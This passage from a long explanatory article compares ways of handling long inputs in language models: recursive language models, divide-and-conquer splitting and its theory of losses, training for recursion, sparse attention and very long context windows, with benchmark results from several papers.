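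Lumer and colleagues cite a larger OOLONG test of GPT-5 by Cao and colleagues, with 199 questions and inputs from 1,000 to 4 million tokens. GPT-5 scored 59.2% with direct inference and 64.4% as an RLM, a gain of only five points. Nine of the 13 input lengths fit in GPT-5's window, and the model must have answered most of the questions at those lengths correctly to score 59.2% with direct inference.

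The RLM also doesn't always process the whole input. In a published OOLONG run, Qwen3-Coder based its final count on at most 1,000 of 3,182 questions. Its answer was right, but the sample could have produced a wrong one if the counts had been closer.

### The length sweep

Zhang and colleagues also measured how GPT-5's scores change with input length. They ran S-NIAH (the needle-in-a-haystack test), OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs on inputs of about 8,000 to a million tokens (2¹³ to 2²⁰). For each task, the number of questions stayed the same at every length.

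Direct inference performed well on the needle task even as inputs grew, but its accuracy fell on OOLONG, and at even shorter lengths on OOLONG-Pairs. The RLM also lost accuracy with longer inputs, but more slowly. Beyond 2¹⁴ (16,384) tokens, it scored consistently higher than direct inference.

That crossing point is at only 6% of GPT-5's window. If this holds generally, splitting starts to help long before an input is too long to read. The sweep is also the only part of the main experiments that tests the two OOLONG tasks on inputs longer than the window. It doesn't go far past that limit, since 2¹⁸ tokens still fit and 2²⁰ tokens are just under four windows.

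The input length at which the RLM starts to beat the plain model varies between trials. In *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, which also used GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder, the RLM's losses to the plain model were on inputs of up to 131,000 tokens, eight times the length at which Zhang and colleagues found the RLM pulling ahead.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated two of the tests with other open-weight models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and got mixed results:

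| Task | DeepSeek direct | DeepSeek RLM | Kimi direct | Kimi RLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH | 100.0 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 90.0 |
| OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 | 86.6 | 60.0 |

DeepSeek's score of zero is misleading. Wang found that the model had reached correct answers, but the scoring program rejected them because they were inside long explanations. Formatting also hurt the RLM, because Kimi sometimes returned a line of code that would print the answer instead of returning the answer itself.

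Each score comes from a single run on 20 questions, with OOLONG inputs between about 1,000 and 65,000 tokens. Some inputs must have been near the bottom of that range, because the list in one log has only four questions about abbreviations and three about entities. Kimi's loss is therefore compatible with a crossing point at 16,384 tokens. It suggests that an RLM can seriously hurt performance on inputs that a model already handles well.

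### Newer models

Zhang and colleagues' May 2026 revision includes a trial of GPT-5's successor, GPT-5.2, on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems that require long chains of reasoning but not long inputs. The RLM scored 50.6% overall, compared with 38.7% for the plain model. Scores rose sharply in chess and logic but fell from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. With added instructions on how to divide the problems, the RLM reached 65.6% and beat the plain model in every subject. Similar instructions lowered the plain model's overall score to 28.6%.

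Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) report more relevant results in a November follow-up, *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*. They tested two open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family, including Qwen3.8-27B from August 2026, on eight benchmarks with long inputs. The models' average scores are below, including those for versions the researchers trained to work as RLMs.

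| Method | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct inference | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| RLM, no extra training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| RLM, reinforcement learning on short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| RLM, reinforcement learning on practice tasks built for the benchmarks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
| RLM, imitation of successful runs on those practice tasks | not tested | 58.5 |

Without extra training, the RLM was worse than direct inference for the older model and much better for the newer one, Qwen3.8-27B. One benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus with its full collection of about 456 million tokens, inflates the newer model's gain because direct inference inevitably scored zero on it. Without that benchmark, Qwen3.8-27B averages 34.8% directly and 43.4% as an RLM, so the gap shrinks from 15.6 points to 8.6. Direct inference was still ahead on two of the eight benchmarks, including ExpertLongBench, where the inputs are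 only about 31,000 tokens long.

The older model lost, which is another reason to suspect that the direct baseline was too low in the λ-RLM trials, where the RLM always won.

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab also ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to set a target for their trained models, but they ran it only as an RLM. Their results therefore don't show whether an RLM improves on a frontier model that can read a million tokens in one call.

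### Training models to work recursively

Existing models can act as RLMs without being trained to, but they often do it badly. Qwen3-Coder tended to make thousands of sub-calls for simple tasks until Zhang and colleagues added a warning to its instructions. In one OOLONG-Pairs run, it labeled the questions, built a complete list of pairs and stored the list in a variable. It then repeated the work five times and finally wrote out a wrong answer instead of returning the stored list.

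Training can remove some of these mistakes. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a model about one-sixtieth the size of Qwen3-Coder, to imitate the larger model. They ran Qwen3-Coder as an RLM on 750 tasks from LongBenchPro, a benchmark unrelated to their four test tasks. Of the 2,250 resulting runs, they kept the 1,072 that scored above zero and lasted more than one turn. They also corrected common errors in the larger model's output, such as confusing the command for returning a typed answer with the one for returning a stored answer.

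The training data included only the root model's turns. The model can already handle sub-calls, which are ordinary requests about short texts, but it lacks skill at running the session. The trained model, RLM-Qwen3-8B, scored higher than the untrained one on all four test tasks, with a median relative improvement of 28.3%, and was more than three times as fast. Training took only 48 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

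In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning, which reinforces a model's successful attempts at a task. The model practiced on MRCRv2, which requires finding and reproducing particular passages among similar ones. Its practice inputs had 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and two target passages. After training, it did better on inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens with eight target passages, which it had never practiced on.

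This result may not be strong evidence that a model can learn to split short inputs and then split long ones, because MRCRv2 might be too easy for code. The November follow-up found that scaffolds without sub-calls also carried over well to longer MRCRv2 inputs, because a program that finds the passages in a short text also finds them in a long one, without a model having to read the pieces.

The follow-up's OOLONG results are better evidence. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab trained Qwen3-30B on lists of 32,000 tokens and tested it on lists of 256,000. They did the same with five other tasks at various lengths. The plain model often learned the short tasks better than the RLM did, but it lost much of that improvement on the long ones. The RLM's scores on long inputs stayed close to its scores on short ones. On OOLONG, code can't do the labeling, so the model had to keep using sub-calls on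 short pieces, and a longer list only required more sub-calls.

They attribute this to the input each call receives. A list eight times as long is unfamiliar to a model that reads it whole. In an RLM, the root model can write nearly the same program as before, and each sub-call still gets a short batch of questions, so every call resembles something the model can already do.

The best model in the table above, RLM-27B, needed more specific training. Claude Opus 5.5 studied separate examples from each of the eight benchmarks and designed practice tasks with different content that the same splitting program could solve. Qwen3.8-27B then learned from 8,015 successful root-model runs and a smaller set of sub-call runs. Its average rose from 46.1% to 58.5%, and it used about half as many tokens. Because the practice tasks shared the benchmarks' structure, the gain is weak evidence that the model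 would improve on unfamiliar kinds of work. Reinforcement learning on general short tasks raised the average by only 2.4 points.

The training also raised the share of RLM runs in which Qwen3.8-27B made at least one sub-call, from 43% to 97%. The untrained model made no sub-calls in more than half of its runs, so its advantage over direct inference can't come entirely from having models read the pieces.

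### Does a narrower view help by itself?

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* whether hiding irrelevant text would help a model even if the length of its context didn't matter. They trained small models from scratch to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit at each step. Here, doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is shortened to 6, and adding 1 gives 7.

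The two models had the same architecture and were trained on the same calculations. One read the complete record of the calculation so far, while the other solved each subproblem in a fresh context and passed only the answer back. Yang and colleagues call the second one a recursive language model, but it resembles an RLM only in its isolated calls. It doesn't store an input in a variable or write code.

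Their theory predicts little difference when the test problems resemble the training problems. A model that sees the full record can learn to ignore the irrelevant parts, and doing so takes only a modestly larger model. Suppose that the correct rule for the isolated model takes b bits to describe, and that the learner picks the simplest rule consistent with n training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate is then at most

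(b · ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / n.

The bound for the model with the full record has C · b + C₀ in place of b, where C and C₀ are constants. If b is 1,000, n is 100,000 and δ is 0.05, the isolated model's error is at most about 0.7%. With C = 2 and a negligible C₀, the error of the model with the full record is at most about 1.4%. Both bounds shrink as the number of examples grows.

On unfamiliar problems, the full record is a disadvantage because it can contain shortcuts. For example, an intermediate value might equal the final answer throughout the training data, and copying that value is simpler than doing the calculation. Yang and colleagues prove that if a model finds such a shortcut, and it is simpler than any correct rule for the isolated subproblem, the model must fail on some subproblem from its training data when the surrounding text is removed.

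The experiments fit the theory. Both models were at least 99.6% accurate on calculations up to the longest in training, which had records of 595 tokens. On calculations 1.25 to 1.5 times as long, the isolated model was 99.3% accurate and the model with the full record was 24.5% accurate. Past five times the training length, their accuracy was 76.4% and 9.7%. The researchers also added a copying shortcut to the training data that did not work in the test. There, the model with the full record gave the shortcut's answer 92.7% of the time, while the isolated model was 87.3% accurate.

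This supports the idea that short, isolated calls can be more reliable for reasons other than context rot. It's uncertain how far this applies to large models, because the models tested had only six layers and weren't trained on ordinary language. They were also trained on calculations that were already divided correctly, whereas an RLM has to find a good division itself. And in these expressions, the answer to a subproblem never depends on anything outside it, unlike the meaning of a contract clause that relies on a definition 200 pages earlier.

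## The conditional case: it depends on what is lost at the cuts

*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu et al., 2025, revised 2026) builds a theory around cases like that contract clause, where a cut separates passages that depend on each other. It argues that splitting beats direct inference only when the gain from shorter inputs outweighs the losses from cutting the text and merging the results.

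Their system is simpler than λ-RLM or an RLM. It cuts the input once, into equal pieces that don't overlap. A "worker" model reads each piece in a leaf call, and a "manager" model performs the merge step. The workers don't have access to each other's pieces, and the manager receives only their answers.

### Three sources of loss

Task loss occurs when no single piece contains all the information needed. If page 1 of a novel mentions a scar and page 100 mentions a man with a scar, a worker that reads only one of those pages can't connect them. Aggregator loss comes from mistakes in merging, such as a manager dropping a correct answer. Model loss comes from workers' mistakes in reading their own pieces.

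*LLM×MapReduce*, an earlier splitting system, drew a related distinction between dependency, where interpreting one piece requires information from another, and conflict, where two pieces yield answers that disagree. Conflict can arise even when every worker reads its piece correctly, for example when a company's address changes halfway through a file. The manager then has to choose between the answers.

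Xu and colleagues give each source of loss a fidelity, the share of accuracy that survives it. Suppose that a split system faces 100 questions. With perfect workers and a perfect manager, it would still miss the questions whose evidence lies on both sides of a cut. If it got 90 right, task fidelity would be 0.90. With a real manager in place of the perfect one, it might get 72 right, which is 80% of 90, so aggregator fidelity is 0.80. With real workers as well, it might get 54 right, which is 75% of 72, so model fidelity is 0.75. The accuracy of the whole system is the product of the three:

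ρ_sys = ρ_task · ρ_agg · ρ_model = 0.90 · 0.80 · 0.75 = 0.54.

Taking minus the natural logarithm of each fidelity turns the product into a sum of log losses:

L_sys = L_task + L_agg + L_model = 0.105 + 0.223 + 0.288 = 0.616.

Both equations are exact. When the losses are small, ordinary error rates nearly add up too. For example, fidelities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.95 give a total error of 9.7%, close to the 10% sum of the individual errors (2%, 3% and 5%). In the example with larger losses, the individual errors of 10%, 20% and 25% add up to 55%, but the actual error is 46%.

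Direct inference doesn't cut the input or merge answers, so it loses accuracy only through the model's own errors, but the model must read a much longer input. In the example, splitting is more accurate if the same model would get fewer than 54 questions right by reading everything at once.

These fidelities are hard to measure because nobody has perfect workers to put into a real system. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a final score doesn't show the losses separately, so they vary the size of the pieces and infer from the changes in score which loss is the largest.

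### Proposition 3.1

The central result, Proposition 3.1, is that splitting beats direct inference on sufficiently long inputs if the log loss of direct inference grows faster than linearly with input length and the loss per piece is bounded.

To see why, keep the pieces at a fixed length of ℓ tokens, so that an input of T tokens makes T/ℓ pieces. If each piece adds at most B to the total log loss, the split system loses at most

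(T/ℓ) · B.

That is a straight line when plotted against T. A quantity that grows faster than linearly eventually exceeds any straight line, so at some length direct inference must have the larger loss.

Suppose the log loss of direct inference is 0.01 at 10,000 tokens and grows with the square of the length. Suppose also that the split system uses 10,000-token pieces, each of which adds 0.01 for reading and 0.02 for cutting and merging. The accuracies are then as follows.

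| Input length in tokens | Direct log loss | Direct accuracy | Split log loss | Split accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.04 | 96% | 0.06 | 94% |
| 30,000 | 0.09 | 91% | 0.09 | 91% |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 37% | 0.30 | 74% |
| 200,000 | 4.00 | 2% | 0.60 | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | practically 0% | 3.00 | 5% |

Direct inference is slightly better than splitting below 30,000 tokens and much worse above. But the better method can still perform poorly. At a million tokens, splitting beats direct inference with an accuracy of only 5%.

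Many tasks don't satisfy the bound on the loss per piece. If the answer needs two facts that never reach the same call, task fidelity is zero, the log loss is infinite, and splitting can't beat direct reading at any length. The bound can also fail gradually as the input gets longer. When any two pieces might hold related facts, the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of pieces, so the loss per piece may keep rising.

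An earlier version of the paper assumed limits on task and aggregator loss only up to a certain number of pieces. This is realistic, because a manager combining 10,000 partial answers also has a long input to read. But if the number of pieces can't increase, the pieces must get longer as the input grows, and eventually they won't fit in the workers' context windows.

The other condition, that direct log loss grows faster than linearly, is just as important. If it grows only linearly, accuracy decays exponentially and the proposition does not apply. The log losses of the split system and direct inference could then both grow linearly, and whichever grew faster would be worse at every length.

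The earlier version's argument that loss grows faster than linearly isn't convincing. Xu and colleagues reasoned that if growth were linear, ten pieces would together lose as much as the whole input, and splitting would bring no gain. Since splitting brought a large gain in a test where models looked up one entry in a long list, they concluded that growth must be faster than linear. But this reasoning adds up the losses of all the pieces, while the answer in that test depends mostly on the one piece that contains the entry. Reading a tenth of the list is easier than reading all of it even if loss grows linearly. Measuring accuracy on unsplit inputs of many lengths is a better guide to how fast the loss grows.

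### The second smallest number

Instructions to the workers can greatly affect how much a system loses when it merges their outputs. *Plan, divide, and conquer* (2026), a post by Together AI, where several of the researchers work, illustrates this with the task of finding the second-smallest number in a long list.

If each worker returns only the second smallest number in its piece, the manager may be unable to find the second smallest number in the whole list. Suppose one piece contains 3, 8 and 9 and the other contains 5, 6 and 7. The workers correctly return 8 and 6, but the answer for the whole list is 5, which neither worker returned because it is the smallest number in its piece.

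If each worker returns its two smallest numbers instead, the manager receives 3, 8, 5 and 6 and can pick out the 5. This always works, because any number among the two smallest in the whole list must also be among the two smallest in its own piece.

In the system of Xu and colleagues, a planner model writes such instructions. It is given the original request, is told that the input will arrive in pieces, and writes one prompt for the workers and another for the manager. It is then given some of the system's failures on a separate set of examples and revises the prompts once. Xu and colleagues stopped at one revision because repeated changes could fit the prompts too closely to those examples.

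Scores on the number task and on a set of multiple-choice questions were visibly higher with the planner's prompts than with simple handwritten ones. But not every planner prompt looks helpful. For a multiple-choice question about how people planned to dress for a graduation, the prompt directed each worker to focus on only one of the four answers, so a worker might ignore evidence in its piece for the other three.

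Some tasks have no equivalent of the two-smallest trick. If the workers had to help find the median of a long list in one pass, each would have to return its entire piece, since any number in it might be the median. The manager would then have to read the whole list directly.

### Experiments with models from 2024

Xu and colleagues tested five models released in 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. Qwen had a context window of 32,000 tokens, and the others had 128,000. In each split system, the same model served as both workers and manager, and Qwen was always the planner.

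The researchers adapted six tasks from the benchmarks InfiniteBench and LongBench-v2 and prepared them at different lengths. The tasks were looking up the value stored under a key, finding a particular number in a list, answering open questions, answering multiple-choice questions, summarizing, and identifying a character from a long dialogue.

The scores below are for inputs of 128,000 tokens, on a scale from 0 to 100. The "pieces" columns give the best result from pieces of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens (up to 32,000 for Qwen). Scores for open questions and summaries measure overlap with a reference answer, and scores for the other tasks measure accuracy.

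| Task | GPT-4o mini, direct | GPT-4o mini, pieces | Llama 70B, direct | Llama 70B, pieces | Qwen 72B, pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key lookup | 60 | 100 | 15 | 100 | 100 |
| Number in a list | 11 | 55 | 9 | 57 | 46 |
| Open questions | 23 | 42 | 56 | 63 | 48 |
| Multiple choice | 31 | 48 | 23 | 46 | 54 |
| Summary | 13 | 15 | 19 | 28 | 29 |
| Character | 19 | 18 | 18 | 17 | 15 |

Both models that could read the input directly did better on five of the six tasks when it was split. Choosing the best piece size after seeing the results favors splitting somewhat, but with 16,000-token pieces on every task, both models would still have done better with splitting on the same five, though Llama's gain on multiple choice would shrink to three points.

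Weaker models reading split input beat GPT-4o on some tasks but not others. On the number task, GPT-4o scored 33 when it read the whole list, well below the best score each of the three weaker models reached with split input. Piece size still mattered, since Qwen scored only 31 with 32,000-token pieces. On key lookup, GPT-4o scored 100 at every length, so the weaker models could only match it. Xu and colleagues report that splitting roughly matched or beat GPT-4o on the question and summary tasks, but not on the character task.

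The gain is clearest on the number task, but that is an odd task to give a language model. A short program can sort the list and return the right number every time, and an agent that can run code would probably write one. The gains on questions and summaries are smaller but more relevant to ordinary documents.

Splitting can't make up for a model that fails on short inputs. Llama 3B found the right number only 23% of the time in lists of 1,000 tokens, so its workers would have made many mistakes even on very small pieces.

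### When splitting helps and when it hurts

According to the theory, the effect of splitting depends on which loss is largest. If task loss and model loss are both small, splitting changes little. If model loss is larger, splitting helps, as in the tasks with numbers, questions and summaries. If task loss is larger, as in the character task, splitting hurts unless the manager gets back nearly the whole text.

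Xu and colleagues put key lookup in the group where both losses are small. That fits GPT-4o, which never missed, but not Llama 70B. Llama's accuracy was perfect up to 32,000 tokens but fell to 91% at 64,000 and 15% at 128,000, so splitting made a large difference. Model loss depends on the model as much as on the task.

The labels are also less useful for new tasks than they might seem. The researchers infer which loss dominates partly from how a task's score changes with piece size, so they need the results of splitting to decide which group a task belongs in. Predicting the group for each task before running it would have been a harder test of the theory.

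On the character task, scores fell most when the input was split into small pieces. Llama 70B scored 18 when it read the input directly, 17 with pieces of 64,000 tokens and 4 with pieces of 1,000. One would expect this if the clues lie far apart, because smaller pieces separate more of them. But all the scores are low, so neither method worked well for these models.

Xu and colleagues tried overlapping neighboring pieces by 1,000 tokens with Llama 70B. The overlap left the character score unchanged and lowered the open-question score from 63 to 54 with pieces of 16,000 tokens. An overlap can keep a sentence whole that a cut would divide, but it can't put clues that are 50,000 tokens apart in the same piece.

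Other systems change how information moves between pieces. In *Chain of Agents*, the workers read in order, and later workers can use what earlier ones found. *Long Context Scaling* presents a system that can return to selected pieces when the order of events matters, as with a flashback in a novel. Both systems make the workers less independent, so they can't all run at once.

Retrieval was a poor substitute for splitting in these tests. Searching for relevant passages with BM25 raised Llama 70B's key-lookup score from 15 to 81, but splitting raised it to 100. On open questions, BM25 lowered the score from 56 to 14, and searching by similarity of meaning lowered it to 38.

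### Choosing the piece size from a few samples

Shorter pieces are easier to read, but they separate more related facts and leave the manager with more answers to combine. The best size is often in the middle, and it varied widely across the tests in the table. Llama 70B did best with pieces of 4,000 tokens on multiple choice, 8,000 on summaries and 16,000 on open questions.

λ-RLM calculates a piece size in advance, whereas Xu and colleagues propose finding it by trial. They run every candidate size on a few randomly chosen documents and keep the size with the highest score. With seven sizes and five documents, this takes 35 runs of the system, whereas a full search would run every size on every document.

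They tried this with three models on open questions and summaries, which makes six cases:

| Documents per size | Cases in which the chosen size matched the best score | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 of 6 | 8 points |
| 5 | 4 of 6 | 4 points |
| 10 | 5 of 6 | 1 point |

Together AI says that five sample documents are enough to find the best chunk size. They were enough in four of six cases, and the loss was small in the other two. Three were too few, although Xu and colleagues describe three to five as nearly optimal.

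The method works best if scores rise to a single peak and then fall as the pieces get longer, but real scores are less regular. GPT-4o mini scored 55 on the number task with pieces of 4,000 tokens, 50 with 16,000 and 55 with 32,000. When several sizes do about equally well, picking the wrong one lowers the score only a little. For someone with a new kind of document, a small trial like this is probably more useful than working out in advance which loss will dominate. The trial could also include direct inference.

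### Does every problem have a recursive solution?

Yang, Srebro and Li prove in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) that any computable problem has a recursive solution in which each call needs a far smaller context than one continuous run would. This seems to conflict with the idea that some tasks are hard to split.

The recursive model, like the isolated model in the arithmetic experiments, solves each subproblem in a fresh context and passes back only the answer. Each call to solve a subproblem pauses the current context, and calls can be nested to any depth. The model attends only to the newest context, while the paused ones remain in storage.

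Let n be the length of the input and S the size of the active context, with S at least n. By Theorem 1, a recursive model with an active context proportional to S can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in 2^(O(S)) steps, a number exponential in S. A model that reasons in a single growing text has to fit all its reasoning into the window, so with S tokens it can't solve problems that take an ordinary computer much more than S² steps.

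One of the proofs breaks a computation into questions about its earlier steps. To find a machine's state at step t, the model needs the machine's state at step t − 1 and the contents of the memory cell the machine was reading. It finds each with a separate call, which in turn depends on a still earlier step. Each call needs only the input, a step number and a memory position, rather than the history of the computation. For a computation of a trillion steps, the step number takes 40 binary digits, so the active context is only slightly longer than the input.

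Using less context this way takes much more time. The calls may be nested as many levels deep as there are steps, and the model may answer the same question repeatedly unless the system stores the answers.

The theorem requires deep recursion. Yang, Srebro and Li also prove that, given the same amount of context, a recursive model with a fixed number of levels can solve no more problems than a model that uses compaction well. They apply this result to the RLM of Zhang and colleagues, whose main experiments used one level of sub-calls. But the result only covers which problems are solvable in principle, and one system can be more accurate than another even if it can't solve more problems.

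The theorem doesn't show that splitting works for the character task, because it doesn't involve splitting the input. S is at least n, so the active context has room for the whole input, and in the proof every call has access to all of it. Recursion reduces the space needed for reasoning. Yang, Srebro and Li point out that it can't make a call's context shorter than the text the call has to process. They note that the difficulty in a needle-in-a-haystack task is accessing the right part of the input, and that recursion helps only once that part is in the active context or the model has another way to fetch it.

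The theorem also assumes that the model carries out every step correctly. Real models make mistakes, and one that averaged an error per billion steps would make about a thousand in a trillion steps. Yang, Srebro and Li reply that a single long chain of reasoning would face the same problem, and that recursion at least discards faulty reasoning when a call ends. However, the faulty answer still goes back to the context that made the call.

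Their experiments show both the benefit of recursion and the errors that remain. They trained a small model to judge positions in Go on a 4×4 board by following the search of an exact solver. On searches longer than those in training, the recursive version reproduced the whole search correctly 38.5% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a version that wrote everything in one text. In a separate measurement, on positions like those in training, the longest active context was 54 tokens for the recursive version and 16,356 for the single-text version.

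In another test, a model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned to solve logic puzzles recursively, got 98% of the easy puzzles right, 95% of the medium ones and 64% of the hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model without this training, scored 88%, 65% and 51%. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of recursion and training, and the puzzles had at most 50 clauses, so it provides little evidence about long documents.

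Still, the exception for models that can fetch text applies to RLMs. In Xu and colleagues' system, a worker that finds a clue on page 100 can't go back to page 1. In an RLM, the root model can learn of the clue from one sub-call, then search the stored input for the earlier page or send both pages to another sub-call. Part of what Xu and colleagues count as task loss may therefore come from reading each piece only once, and their character scores don't show that an RLM would fail at the same task.

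## The case for reading the whole input at once

An RLM can return to an earlier page, but only if the root model identifies that page as possibly relevant. Developers of models with very long windows would rather avoid this problem by putting the whole input into one call. The model then still has page 1 in its context when it reaches page 100, whether or not anyone suspected a connection between them. This avoids what Xu and colleagues call task loss and aggregator loss.

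Subquadratic's *How SSA Makes Long Context Practical* (2026) applies this argument to codebases, contracts and company records. The company says that when systems fail on this material, it is usually because the evidence is scattered and "meaningful only when multiple pieces are held in view at once", and rarely because the answer is absent. In *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues at Subquadratic argue that retrieval, chunking and agent scaffolds exist largely because dense attention takes so much computation on long inputs, though they concede that these methods often work.

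Direct inference also needs no plan, because a model with the whole text in its context can decide what matters after reading it. λ-RLM's model has to pick a task type after seeing only the input's length and a short preview. If the plan is bad, the answer can be wrong even when every worker reads its piece accurately. For example, a search for the second-smallest number in the whole input can lose that number if each worker returns only the second-smallest number in its piece.

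Companies that filter their data to suit the questions they expect can have problems when someone asks a different one, Dotson (2026) writes in a SiliconANGLE article on Subquadratic's model Savant. The company's chief executive, Alex Whedon, tells Dotson that customers typically use only 100,000 to 200,000 tokens even when the model accepts a million, and that giving it much more can improve their existing applications. The interview includes no measurements of the improvement.

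Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* goes further and argues that a model could learn on the job by keeping a long record of its past work in context. The article estimates that context lengths grow 30-fold a year. Growth among the leading models has since been much slower, with less than a fourfold increase from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

### How developers lengthen the window

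The most direct method is to train on longer sequences. Subquadratic can train its model Savant on sequences of several million tokens because its attention method requires little enough compute to use during training as well.

Developers also adjust how the model represents positions. The basic attention calculation ignores word order, so the model needs a separate signal for each token's position. Many models use rotary encoding, which rotates the numbers representing a token by an angle that depends on its position. The difference between two tokens' angles indicates how far apart they are. When an input is longer than those in training, some of these differences are new to the model, and it may become much less accurate.

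A simple remedy is to compress the positions. If the new inputs are four times as long as the training inputs, the program divides every position by four. This brings the angles back into the range seen in training but makes neighboring tokens harder to tell apart. YaRN, a method from 2023, mainly compresses the slow rotations, which track long distances, and leaves the fast ones unchanged. ALiBi lowers the score for each pair of tokens in proportion to their distance, without using rotation.

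NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory* describes another approach, which compresses the context by training the model on it as the model reads. Like a summary, this could lose a detail needed to answer a later question.

The compute needed for dense attention grows quadratically with input length, and training on longer sequences or adjusting the positions doesn't change that. At hundreds of thousands of tokens, attention takes more compute than any other part of the model, according to NVIDIA's *Co-Designing Sparse Attention for Efficient Long-Context Inference* (2026).

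### How sparse attention works

The standard calculation, as *From Quadratic to Linear* gives it in a survey of sparse methods, is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V.

Q, K and V are tables with one row per token, and d is the length of a row in K. In dense attention, the model does the following in each layer:

1. It computes a query, a key and a value for every token. The query represents what information would be useful at that token, the key represents what the token has to offer, and the value is the information it passes on.
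2. It compares each token's query with the keys of all the tokens up to that point, which produces a score for each pair.
3. The softmax function turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. The model averages the values using those weights, and the result updates its representation of the token.

The second step causes the quadratic cost. For a million tokens, the full table of scores would take 2 terabytes for a single attention head, and a model has many heads.

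With sparse attention, the model first selects a limited number of earlier positions for each token, then computes scores, weights and averages for those alone. If it selects 2,000 positions per token, a million-token input requires about 2 billion comparisons instead of 500 billion. A four-million-token input requires about 8 billion instead of 8 trillion.

The difficulty is choosing the positions without much computation. A fixed pattern, such as the most recent 2,000 tokens, takes almost none but misses anything important further back. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses a method called DSA, which gives every earlier token a rough score and keeps the tokens that score highest. Each score takes little computation, but the number of scores still grows with the square of the input's length. Subquadratic says that its method, SSA, also selects positions by their content, can reach any part of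 the input, and keeps the computation for both selection and attention proportional to length. By its figures, an SSA layer needs 23 times less computation than a dense attention layer at 128,000 tokens and 575 times less at four million.

Sparse attention weakens the claim that direct reading relates every passage to every other. At each step, the model can select any earlier token but skips most of them, and a relevant token it skips contributes nothing at that step. This selection resembles retrieval, but it is much finer because it runs again for every token, and training can improve it along with the rest of the model.

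Developers have also reduced the memory that long inputs require. three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026) estimates that in 2022 a million tokens would have needed more than 130 terabytes on top of the model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, needs 890 megabytes. FlashAttention avoids storing the table of scores. Other techniques shrink the stored keys and values by sharing them between heads, compressing them or recording them with fewer digits.

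### SubQ Savant and Fern

According to Subquadratic, SubQ Savant takes 10.28 seconds to produce its first token on a million-token input and 45 seconds on four million tokens, its full window. Four times the text takes 4.4 times as long, close to the linear growth the company promises. Under purely quadratic growth, the longer input would take about 164 seconds.

At four million tokens, Savant scores 92.6% on RULER, a benchmark whose 13 tasks Mai and Attia (2025), in *HELM Long Context*, sort into retrieval, multi-hop tracing, aggregation and question answering. Eight of the 13 are variants of the needle test, so the average depends mostly on retrieval. If Savant scored 100% on those eight, its average on the other five would be only about 81%.

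杨 (2026), in *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发*, reports that the ten-million-token window of Mirendil's Fern 0.1 can hold nearly 500,000 lines of code, or dozens of complete agent runs, without splitting them. Mirendil's RULER scores for Fern are 100% for finding one needle, 90% for picking the right needle from several similar ones (multi-key retrieval), and 45% for questions that require combining facts (multi-hop).

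These figures suggest that extreme length impairs the ability to combine facts more than the ability to find them. If a question needed two facts and Fern found each of them 90% of the time, independently, it would have both 81% of the time, far more than 45%. Length may not explain the whole gap, since multi-hop questions are harder in short texts too. Mirendil had not yet published its full long-context results when 杨 wrote in late October.

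The main reason to read the whole input at once is to combine facts that are far apart in it. If a user needs only one fact, a keyword search may find it for much less money.

### The objection from Nvidia

Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) argue in *You don't need long context* that models can do long tasks almost as well, and sometimes better, with short contexts. They tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 13 benchmarks, seven with long inputs and six with agents whose record of past actions can grow long.

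For the long inputs, the text was stored in files, and the model used a command line to search for words and read up to 8,000 characters at a time. When its context reached a threshold, often 12,000 tokens, it wrote a summary and started again with only the task and the summary. For one question, the model had to translate a sentence from the Kalamang language using a grammar of about a million characters. It searched for a word from the sentence and read 36 lines around a match.

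The method combines offloading with compaction. It doesn't cut the text into pieces for separate leaf calls, so it is evidence for short contexts rather than for decomposition. Most runs on the long inputs needed few or no summaries because the model read little of the text.

The table gives average scores in percent. The total context limit for selective reading was 16,000 tokens, except on the needle test, where it was 48,000.

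| Benchmark | Opus, full input | Opus, selective | GPT, full input | GPT, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| LOONG | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| AA-LCR | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Needle in a haystack | 60.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
| RULER | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |
| Counting-Stars | 98.5 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| BABILong | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |

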